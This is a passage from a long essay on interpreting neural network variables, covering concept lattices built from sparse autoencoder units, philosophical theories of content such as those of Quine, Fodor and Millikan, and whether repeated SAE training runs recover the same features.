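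The choice of concepts also affects whether a variable looks polysemantic. N3 is active on a poodle and a car. English has no single word for that pair, but {poodle, car} is a single node in the lattice. Zhang and colleagues cite a recent proposal by Nick Cammarata that the well-known neuron for cats and cars detects one shape that both share. If so, the neuron is polysemantic when the list of concepts is "cat, car" but has one meaning when the list includes the shape. The lattice is the same for both lists, so we can't use it to decide which list is better.

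### First letters in a language model

Their largest experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and 36 SAEs that other researchers had trained on it. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made up of English letters. There were 26 main human concepts, one for each possible first letter. For example, the concept "starts with s" is the set of tokens that start with s.

Exact formal concept analysis was of little use here because it requires a variable to be active on every input in a concept, and few selective units are active on every token in a set of thousands. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the requirement to 70% of the tokens, but a concept can then lose tokens because its units may miss different ones. For example, if a concept has five tokens and three units, one active on all five tokens and the others each missing a different token, all three units pass, but only three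 of the tokens activate all of them. With real SAEs, this kind of loss left 84% of letters in Top-K SAEs, and 99% in ReLU SAEs, outside the node meant to represent them.

They represented each letter by the smallest single unit active on at least 70% of its tokens. This is sensible, but it gives up the guarantees of closure, including that a narrower concept receives a narrower set.

Only 5% of the 936 pairings of an SAE with a letter produced a close match, in which at least 70% of the tokens that activated the unit began with the letter. In the most common case, the unit was active on nearly all the tokens that began with the letter, but the full set of tokens that activated it was 2.7 times as large. The unit for b, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The extra tokens tended to have the letter in second place, and Zhang and colleagues describe the unit's content as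 roughly "the letter near the start".

Even that label fits poorly. Simple rules such as "contains the letter", and rules written by a language model, had F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65 across the whole vocabulary. One rule for b had scored 0.93 on a smaller held-out sample, but that sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of matching the groups' natural proportions, which made broad rules look better than they were.

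They then tested whether the units preserve relations between broader and narrower human concepts. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", and weekdays belong among words about time. As a control, they replaced each narrower concept with a random subset of the broader one, keeping the size the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs with each outcome.

| Narrower and broader concept | Narrower unit inside the broader one | Same unit for both | Neither inside the other | No suitable unit for the broader one |
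|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix, first letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random subset, first letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list, such as weekdays, and its group | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random subset, group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

The units rarely reproduced the human order. In many cases one unit stood for both concepts, so the SAE had no separate node for the narrower one. The outcome in the third column is more surprising, because random subsets seldom produced it. The prefix "tw" shows how it arises. In one SAE, the unit for w is active on about half as many tokens as the unit for t, and on enough "tw" tokens to qualify as the unit for "tw". This places "tw" under w instead of t. If the units track letters near the start of a word, "tw" belongs under both.

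Despite this result, Gemma may still represent that "tw" words start with t. The result depends on selecting one small unit for each concept, and a simple probe on the model's activations identified the first letter correctly 95.8% of the time.

### A lattice of 269,580 units

To study the order among the units themselves, Zhang and colleagues combined 269,580 units from all 36 SAEs. They left out units active on very few tokens or on more than half of them. They counted unit A as below unit B if at least 70% of the tokens that activated A also activated B. For each unit, they found the smallest unit above it.

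In some of these pairs, the lower unit seems to represent a subkind of what the upper unit represents. For example, units for Reuters and CNN both lie below a unit for news media. Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model, was used to test how common this is. It wrote a short rule for each unit based on tokens that did and did not activate it, then applied the rule to new tokens in a separate query. A pair passed if the lower unit's tokens fit the upper unit's rule but the upper unit's other tokens did not fit the lower unit's rule.

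| Share of tokens that activate the upper unit | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

In the control pairs, another unit of the same size replaced the upper unit, and none of these pairs passed. The 70% in the top row is therefore a real success, and it required no human labels. But 87% of the units that lay below another unit lay below one in the broadest group, so most inclusions in the lattice were not relations of kind to subkind. A unit active on a large share of the vocabulary can easily include a narrow one without having a related meaning. Zhang and colleagues also found that the directions of lower and upper units were nearly at right angles, and they attribute the inclusions to how the tokens are distributed, not to the directions.

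A unit's position in the lattice revealed little about its meaning. Of all the units, 89% matched no letter, prefix or form (a leading space or a capital). In a random sample, Claude found a rule for 79% of units, but only 26% of units had a rule that passed on new tokens. The paper concludes that units above, below and outside the inclusions are about equally easy to explain once matched for size. However, 22% of the units above and 22% of those below had a rule that passed, compared with 7% of those with no inclusions. With 60 units per group, this is weak evidence that position matters.

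The meets were more promising. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of units that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict, and examined the tokens that activated both. Hardly any of these meets matched an existing unit, but 37 of them each had a rule that described them well, with an F1 above 0.7. The meet of a unit for ancient peoples and places and a unit for outdated things contained words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". The meet of a unit for forms of "add" and a unit for verbs of arranging consisted of verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", with an F1 of 0.94. Someone labelling each unit separately would probably miss that group.

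Claude sorted the 37 good meets into 14 clear conjunctions, 16 partial ones and 7 new concepts. This breakdown deserves caution because Claude's judgments of whether a meet captured what two units shared did not predict how well the rule worked on new tokens. Frequent joint activity also does not guarantee a meaningful node. Claude found no pattern it could describe in six of the 120 meets, including one from a pair active together 18 times as often as chance.

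All these results concern single tokens from one model, so they cover spelling and word meaning but not the meaning of whole sentences. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and added several analyses, including the count of letters in second place, after seeing their first results.

### Attributes as half-spaces

The columns of these tables were variables without names. One can instead start with named attributes, such as "can fly", and look for directions that represent them. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, takes this approach. If *v* is a model's list of activations for a word and *d* is the direction for an attribute, the word counts as having the attribute when

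*v* · *d* ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. The words that pass lie on one side of a flat boundary, in what mathematicians call a half-space. A concept is then the region where several half-spaces overlap. "Bird" might require flying, having feathers and laying eggs, and "bird of prey" adds hunting. The meet of two concepts requires all the attributes of both. Their join is the most specific concept that includes both, and so keeps only the attributes they share.

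Xiong proves that these thresholds always produce a complete lattice. Xiong also acknowledges in the proof that formal concept analysis gives a lattice for any table of yes-or-no entries, so thresholds on random directions would produce one too. Evidence that language models organise concepts this way therefore has to come from the experiments.

The experiments used five parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind and subkind. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so GPT-4o chose them and decided which words had which. For the 7,342 animal terms and 100 attributes, that came to more than 700,000 yes-or-no entries, which Xiong treats as the ground truth. For each attribute, the experiments then fitted the direction that best separated the words GPT-4o had marked as having it from the rest.

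The first test compared the resulting half-spaces with GPT-4o's entries. The second used the words' positions along all the directions to predict which WordNet concepts include which others. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines use averaged embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words) instead of fitted directions.

| Domain | Attributes, fitted directions | Attributes, baseline | Inclusion, fitted directions | Inclusion, baseline |
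|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave broadly similar results. According to the paper, fitted directions beat the baseline for inclusion in every domain, but its figures for Mistral on plants are 57.1 for the fitted directions and 60.5 for the baseline. Results were usually better in concrete domains than in abstract ones.

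The attribute scores are limited evidence because they measure how well a direction reproduces GPT-4o's entries, and language models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The inclusion test is stronger because its answers come from WordNet, although it still relies on directions fitted to GPT-4o's entries. Each direction is also in effect a probe, so it doesn't show whether the model being studied uses the information.

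The tests of meet and join are harder to interpret. For each domain, Xiong ranked candidates for the meet and join of 200 pairs of concepts, and on average the method ranked the correct answers higher than the baselines did. But the scoring formula appears to conflict with the definition. Suppose "bird" scores 0.9 on flying and 0.1 on hunting, and "predator" scores the reverse. Their meet should score high on both, since a bird of prey flies and hunts, but the formula takes the smaller value for each attribute, which gives 0.1 on both. For the join, which should keep only what the two concepts share, it takes the larger value, which gives 0.9 on both.

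Some of the published examples also look wrong. The top candidates for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "foal", but a pony is a kind of horse, not a kind of zebra. The joins are more sensible. The top candidates for the join of "dog" and "wolf" are "predator", "animal" and "canine".

### What a lattice adds to a range of labels

A lattice can show that a label is more specific than the evidence supports. If "wa" and "w" lead to the same unit, that unit offers no basis for the narrower label. Anyone who calls N2 a wolf variable can see from its node that the poodle activates it too. This check is useful to someone who reports a range of labels because the poodle appears in the node even if they didn't think to list "canine".

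But the check depends on what the table includes. Without the wolf, "dog" and "canine" would describe the same set, and the lattice would not show which picture to add to separate them. Changing the cut-off for activity can move units within the lattice, and a larger SAE that splits a broad unit into narrower ones adds columns to the table. The lattice therefore describes how a particular set of variables divides a particular set of inputs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their figures are counts of overlaps between sets of tokens, and that formal concept analysis organises these overlaps without measuring anything new.

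Researchers also still have to name the lattice's nodes by looking at the inputs in each one and finding a phrase for what they share, which involves all the difficulties of labelling a single variable. The meet of "add" and the verbs of arranging existed as a set of tokens before anyone described it, and other descriptions might fit those tokens equally well.

Some rival labels will remain even if the table contains every possible input. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, so *f* returns the same variables for both, and they have the same closure. Xiong defines concepts through attributes, hoping to improve on treating them as sets of examples. But the method sets each attribute's direction and threshold by comparing the words that GPT-4o marked as having the attribute with the words it marked as lacking it. If GPT-4o marks the same words for "has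 a heart" and "has kidneys", the two attributes receive the same direction and threshold, and they cannot be distinguished in the lattice.

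## The view that labels are tools and no further fact decides between them

On the fourth view, there are facts about what activates a variable and what the variable changes, but when several labels fit all those facts, no further fact makes one of them correct. If "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" both fit, for example, there may be no fact about which is right. Labels are then better or worse depending on what they help people predict or do.

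The case is strongest where the rival labels agree about every possible observation. The best-known argument that such cases exist is about translation.

### Quine's argument

In *Word and Object*, Quine imagines a linguist who says the foreign word "gavagai" in many situations and records whether speakers agree. This would separate "rabbit" from "animal" or "white" as a translation. Neither this method nor pointing would separate "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit part", because rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are always present together.

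The linguist might point to an ear, then to a foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a yes favours "rabbit" over "undetached rabbit part" if the linguist translates the words used in the question as "is the same as". If those words are translated as "belongs to the same rabbit as", a yes also fits "undetached rabbit part". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible.

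The same adjustment works in a neural network. Suppose one variable responds to planes and a later one holds a count. When a picture shows two planes with ten visible parts each, the count is 2. The labels "plane" and "number of planes" fit this result. The first variable can also be labelled "undetached plane parts" if the second is labelled "number of planes the parts belong to" rather than "number of parts", which would be 20. The two sets of labels imply the same values on every input and after every intervention.

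Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that the indeterminacy of translation is only the ordinary underdetermination found in any science. Quine replied that the choice between translation manuals would stay open even if we knew every physical fact. His reply works only if a question has no answer when all the physical facts leave it open.

Gareth Evans's *Identity and Predication* (1975) makes a different objection, based on how words combine. If speakers refuse to call a brown rabbit with a white foot a "white gavagai", they are probably talking about rabbits, not rabbit parts. A defender of Quine can reinterpret "white" too, but each such repair complicates the translation manual. "Plane" is likewise the simpler label for the network, though simplicity might make it only more convenient, not more accurate.

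Quine's argument also implies that researchers have to choose labels together, because a change to one label can compensate for a change to another. This is hard to reconcile with naming SAE units one at a time. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* notes that work on these units seems to challenge the holistic view that meaning in a language model depends on the whole system.

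### The frog's detector

Quine's rival labels are artificial, but biology has a more natural case. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in a frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. Frogs snap at such objects, which in a pond are often flies. The fibres could therefore represent "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing".

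When a small dark pellet moves past the frog, the detector responds and the frog snaps, although the pellet is neither a fly nor food. This could mean that the detector represents small dark moving things, or that it represents flies or food and responded in error. Further tests with pellets won't settle which label is right, because the labels all fit the same responses and differ only in which responses count as errors.

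Jerry Fodor called a general version of this the disjunction problem in *Psychosemantics* (1987). Suppose a mental symbol represents whatever causes it. If both cows and horses on dark nights cause it, then it represents "cow or horse on a dark night", and someone who takes a horse for a cow on a dark night has made no mistake. The label "dogs or that fox" has the same fault.

Fodor's solution was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Horses cause the "cow" symbol only because cows do, so breaking the link with cows would also break the link with horses, but breaking the link with horses would leave the link with cows intact. Researchers could look for this pattern in a network by editing it so that a unit stops responding to dogs, checking whether it still responds to the fox, and then trying the reverse. Flies activate the frog's detector only because they are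 small, dark and moving. Fodor accepted that frogs snap at small black things, so snapping at the pellet is not an error.

### Content from function

Other philosophers tried to use biological function as the missing standard of error. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is defective. If a detector also has a function, it can fail to perform that function.

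In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that what a signal represents depends on the systems that use it. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors survive only when they caught food, so on her theory the detector represents food and misrepresents the pellet. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Karen Neander argues that it depends on what the detector has the function of responding to. Selection favoured detectors triggered by small, dark, moving things, so on her theory the detector represents such things and is accurate about the pellet, even though the pellet isn't food.

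Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle what the frog's detector represents. In the pond, the small dark moving things were flies and the flies were food, so the same frogs survived whichever description we use. Neander answered that selection works through causes, and that darkness and motion caused the detector to respond while nutrition did not. Millikan chose "food" because nutrition did cause the frogs to survive. The history of selection therefore includes facts about both the input and the outcome, but it doesn't show which of them fixes the content.

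Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) instead bases content on whichever relation between a system's internal states and the world explains how the system achieves outcomes that selection or learning has stabilised. This account applies more readily to artificial networks because learning from feedback counts as a stabilising process. Shea accepts that the account can leave some content indeterminate.

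### Can training play the part of natural selection?

The philosopher Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that theories of this kind may look at correlations in the learning environment as well as the evolutionary one. The obvious substitute for selection is the training process, which repeatedly updates a network's weights θ by

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

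where *L* is the average error on the training examples, ∇*L* is its gradient and η is the step size. If two properties apply to exactly the same training examples, describing the examples by one property instead of the other changes nothing in this formula. Fodor's objection to selection therefore has an exact counterpart for training.

A network might still respond to one property and not the other. Suppose every dog in the training pictures wears a collar, and collars never appear without dogs. A unit has the value *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, where *a* is 1 if the picture contains a dog shape and *b* is 1 if it contains a collar. Each is 0 otherwise. Training with squared error pushes the unit towards 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. Since *a* and *b* are always equal, each update changes both weights by the same amount, until the weights add up to 1.

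| Weights before training (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Weights after training | Value for a dog without a collar |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 |

A picture of a dog without a collar shows that the two units respond to different things. But the training data determined only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights came from their starting values, which are usually random. If a variable's function is whatever training rewarded, both units have the same function, and "dog" and "collar" describe it equally well.

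Someone who follows Neander could reply that the dog shape contributed 0.8 of the first unit's correct value, so training rewarded the unit mostly for responding to that shape. That is a reasonable basis for the label "dog", but it doesn't help us choose between "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" if the network sees neither organ and relies on the same visible signs for both.

Language models are also trained in stages that reward different things. In the first stage, a unit for plural subjects reduces the prediction error if the next word is "are", whether or not any keys exist. Chalmers finds it hard to say whether a model trained this way has attitudes mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks such a model can represent at least some of the world's structure. After this stage, developers usually reward models for true answers. Anyone who bases a theory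 of content on training would have to say which stage determines the content.

### Smith's argument against single meanings

The theories of function are meant to identify one content per variable. In 2024 Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, argued against assuming that there always is one. Smith accepted that many directions stand for recognisable things, but disputed the stronger claims that a network represents everything as directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation.

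Smith objects that "single meaning" has no clear standard. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and if "greyhound" is simple too, it's unclear whether it should have its own direction. Smith also raises the case of variables like a loop counter, which records how many times a program's loop has run. The counter has a precise role but may match nothing in the program's input or output, so looking at the inputs that activate it could be useless.

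Smith also doubted that a variable has the same meaning in every context. In small language models, some SAE units appeared to encode whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but had a more specific role on the inputs that activated them most.

These objections are reasons not to give every variable one short label for all inputs, but they don't show that labels are only tools. "Number of passes so far" correctly describes the loop counter for anyone who understands the program, and a unit can have a definite role in one kind of sentence and a different role elsewhere. Both cases are consistent with the view that the model's use of a variable determines what it represents.

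Smith's argument about tacit representation goes further. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can behave as if it knew a rule without containing anything that stands for the rule. The chess program AlphaZero might choose one move over another because a search through many later positions gave the first a higher value. Some variable records the choice, but perhaps none records a reason for it. People can still predict such a system by describing it as if it had reasons, just as they can predict a calculator's output by doing the arithmetic, without knowing how the calculator works inside. This description is a tool, but it applies to the whole system, not to an internal variable.

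One reader asked what experiment could distinguish a network without such features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith suggested looking for a structure that clearly serves the computation but isn't a direction, and pointed to work on features that need more than one dimension. Another reader gave a reason to expect directions: if a network has to make a yes-or-no decision, there is a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two answers. Smith thought only experiments could show how widely this reasoning applies.

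In a later review, Smith more firmly rejected the claim about single meanings. If a model understands a concept by activating a unit for it, we still have to explain how the unit understands the concept. Smith now considers SAEs more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables.

### Facts without a ready word

A variable may also seem to have no definite content because nobody has a word for what it represents. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this should happen often. Their examples include the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised expert players. They suspect that the move was based on a general concept that people did not have.

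Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This is evidence against the tool view, at least for those concepts. If a player can learn a concept and then apply it correctly or incorrectly to a new position, there was something to learn before anyone named it.

Hewitt and colleagues recommend new words partly because familiar ones can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text. If people call its content "sentiment", they can easily assume that it matches the human concept. The name "sentiment_M", with M for machine, signals that it may not. In an experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained new word embeddings on preference data while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They could then control the length and variety of answers by putting these words in a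 prompt. Another new word stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer.

They concede that ordinary language could perhaps describe any machine concept, though the description might be long and awkward. They judge words by a practical standard, which is that a good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. They can therefore agree that words are tools while holding that the concepts exist whether or not anyone names them.

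Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found the right description. His main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a Google vision model from 2014, that responds to both cats and cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the older view that, as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared no feature that explained the neuron's activity. Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape, found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes suppress it. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he noticed the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

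This should make researchers slow to conclude that there is no fact about what a variable represents. A comment under *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the same point with entropy. Someone without that concept might find a variable that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix, and call it polysemantic even though it tracks one quantity.

But people can find a common theme in almost anything, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did with sentences selected using random directions. A new description deserves more confidence if it predicts cases that weren't used to choose it. "V shape" could pass that test by predicting how the variable responds to unfamiliar objects and drawings.

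Cammarata describes a process in language models that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gains related uses as it learns. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one end of a neuron's range) have one main job, often with small offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he could not yet explain 2% to 4%.

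Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the examples still look polysemantic to Nanda.

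The percentages depend heavily on that definition. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies several criteria in current use, including whether a unit has coherent inputs, a short description and a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, the "do it yourself" neuron makes sense as a history of related uses, but "iy" is a poor description of its inputs as a whole.

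HeadTopics also reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape. This raises the same labelling problem as the frog's detector, because "V shape" describes what triggers the neuron, as "small dark moving thing" describes what triggers the detector. If later layers use the neuron to recognise cats and cars, someone who follows Millikan would have a reason to prefer "cat or car".

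### Ascribing whole propositions

Most labels name a concept, such as "bridge" or "plural". Chalmers argues that explaining what an AI system does often requires identifying whole propositions and the system's attitude to them. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system takes a proposition to be true or aims to make it true.

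He proposes "thought logging", a running record of such attitudes. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and an 80% credence that moving the queen to f8 will lead to a win. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he defines attitudes broadly enough that even a thermostat can have them.

Whole propositions seem to allow even more rival labels. A program's queen move could be explained by a desire to win and a belief that the move wins, or by a desire to lose and a belief that the move loses. Chalmers suggests that beliefs and goals have to fit together, so that a system tends to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Both explanations satisfy this principle, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

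In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson allowed an interpreter to use only behaviour. David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. Researchers can also examine an AI system's weights, activations and training history. They could look for the program's estimate of who is winning, change it, and see whether its moves change as the proposed belief and goal imply.

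The way propositions combine also constrains which labels fit. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that uses separate probes for names and countries, and a third that matches names to countries. Together, the probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy from a model. A label for "Greg" then has to work in every proposition about Greg, so a mistaken label has more chances to fail.

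Some labels fail this kind of test. Researchers have edited language models to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, and the edited models also advise people to fly to Rome to see it. But when given a prompt like "Rome has a tower called", they do not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". "Believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is therefore too strong a label for what the edit achieved.

Chalmers also notes that content may depend on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks and behaves just like water. People there would use the word "water" for that chemical, even if the insides of their heads were identical to ours. If this is right, the facts inside an AI system can't always determine the correct label. One option is a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which fits both planets.

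Chalmers's conclusion is more moderate than the tool view. He expects researchers to revise categories like "belief" for AI systems, and thinks several explanations of the same behaviour can be useful. He also reports a widespread belief that a complete theory of content can't be based only on the information a state carries or only on how the state is used. Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while theories based on use often leave content indeterminate. Many theories now combine information and use.

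### What usefulness leaves unexplained

The tool view is right that a label can be good for one purpose and poor for another. "V shape" is more useful than "cat or car" for predicting which drawings will activate the InceptionV1 neuron, but a label that mentions cars may be more useful for explaining how the model recognises vehicles. People with these different purposes can use different labels without calling each other's false.

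But if "V shape" keeps predicting the neuron's response to new drawings, the likely explanation is that the neuron's incoming connections make it respond to edges that meet at a point. That would be a fact about the model even if nobody found the label useful. "Cat or car" might predict the response equally well on photographs of pets and traffic, but its success would depend on the choice of photographs. A label's usefulness on new cases is therefore evidence about what the variable responds to.

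Defenders of the tool view can accept this. They deny only that such facts decide between labels that imply all the same responses and effects. The facts still don't decide between "plane" and "undetached plane parts", or between "heart" and "kidneys" if no difference appears anywhere in the model's behaviour. But the labels in each pair then give the same predictions, so predictive usefulness can't decide between them either.

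People can still choose between labels by brevity and familiarity, and almost everyone would write "plane". But a familiar word also creates expectations. Someone who reads "creature with a heart" may expect the variable to affect what a language model writes about a pulse. If it doesn't, the label has misled them, even if it was chosen only for convenience.

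## Do repeated analyses find the same variables?

The four views disagree about how to label a variable, but they all assume that one has already been found. Suppose a researcher labels an SAE unit "legal language", and a colleague then trains a second SAE on the same activations. The second SAE reconstructs the activations just as well, but none of its units resembles the one the researcher labeled. The label may still be accurate for that unit, but when equally good analyses return different variables, it is unclear whether the label describes something in the model or only one way of dividing up the activations.

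### Changing only the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. An SAE's units come in no particular order, so unit 12 in one need not correspond to unit 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore matched the units using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that here finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.

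Each unit has an encoder direction, which helps determine when it is active, and a decoder direction, which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the units twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a unit as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this test, two SAEs with about 33,000 units each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The share of units found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained, and was still about 35% across nine SAEs for Pythia. Overlap rose with longer training and fell when the SAEs had more units or allowed more of them to be active at once.

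The unshared units were often interpretable, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a second run would find the same unit. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label each unit and then use the label to predict which texts would activate it. One unit's label was about abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and predictions based on it were correct 86.5% of the time. The unit's assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. The researchers picked this pair because the two scores differed so much, and shared units had better labels on average.

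A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. That is far closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but loose for labelling. If one SAE has separate axes for French and legal text, and another has those axes rotated by 45 degrees within their plane, each unit has a cosine of 0.71 with a unit in the other SAE. All the units could then count as shared, even though the first SAE separates French from legal text and the second mixes them.

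### How 30% and 0.80 can both be right

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should treat repeatability as a goal and report it routinely. They think others have given up on it too soon. Unless the same units recur across runs, researchers have to start labelling again each time instead of reusing and improving earlier labels, and circuits built from the units are hard to replicate.

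Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with *n* units each and decoder directions **a**ᵢ and **a**′ⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = max over σ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ |cos(**a**ᵢ, **a**′_σ(i))|

where σ is a one-to-one pairing of the units. The score is the average cosine under the best pairing, ignoring sign. For Top-K SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, it reached 0.80.

When the average cosine is 0.80, the share of pairs that pass the 0.7 threshold could be anywhere from about a third to all of them, not necessarily 80%. This is because a pair with a cosine of 0.69 isn't counted as shared but still raises the total used to compute the average. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for the same SAEs. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between a unit and its closest match was 0.80,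 and 67% of units had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other two runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, a share above 0.7 and the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose side by side, which makes differences between the measures easier to see.

The set-ups also differ. The 30% comes from a much larger model and from SAEs with eight times as many units, and the encoder directions had to match as well. Song and colleagues also tried several settings for each type of SAE and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. Their 0.80 fairly estimates how consistent SAEs can be on a small model, but it is little evidence of how consistent a typical SAE is on a large one.

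The similarity between paired units varied widely with how often they were active. The rarest units, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. Pairs with higher cosines also tended to have labels closer in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of the labels from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs with cosines above 0.58 and 1.7 for those below 0.12.

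Song and colleagues found that Top-K SAEs were the most consistent, whereas Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) supports Paulo and Belrose's finding. The table shows its results for SAEs trained on GPT-2 with about 60 active units per token. Stable units have a match in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable units in at most 5%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

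| Type of SAE | Explained variance | Stable units | Unstable units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Hierarchical Top-K | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| Top-K | 89% | 52% | 10% |

ReLU SAEs were the most repeatable and also the least accurate, so choosing an SAE purely for consistency has a cost.

Agreement between runs is different from correctness. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known directions. When the SAE had 160 units for 80 true directions, its match with the true directions was 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Because there were more units than directions, each run could choose a different set of good approximations to the same directions. A method can also give consistent results without finding the right variables. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, normally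 gives the same answer every time on the same data, but few people would conclude from this that it has found a language model's concepts.

### Equally good SAEs with different units

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that an SAE's performance is a poor guide to whether it has found the right units. The paper compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. With only 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several other scores were close to those of the full SAE, but the units were not. The table gives the share of units that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict test for Gemma-2-2B.

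| Training tokens | Top-K variant | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

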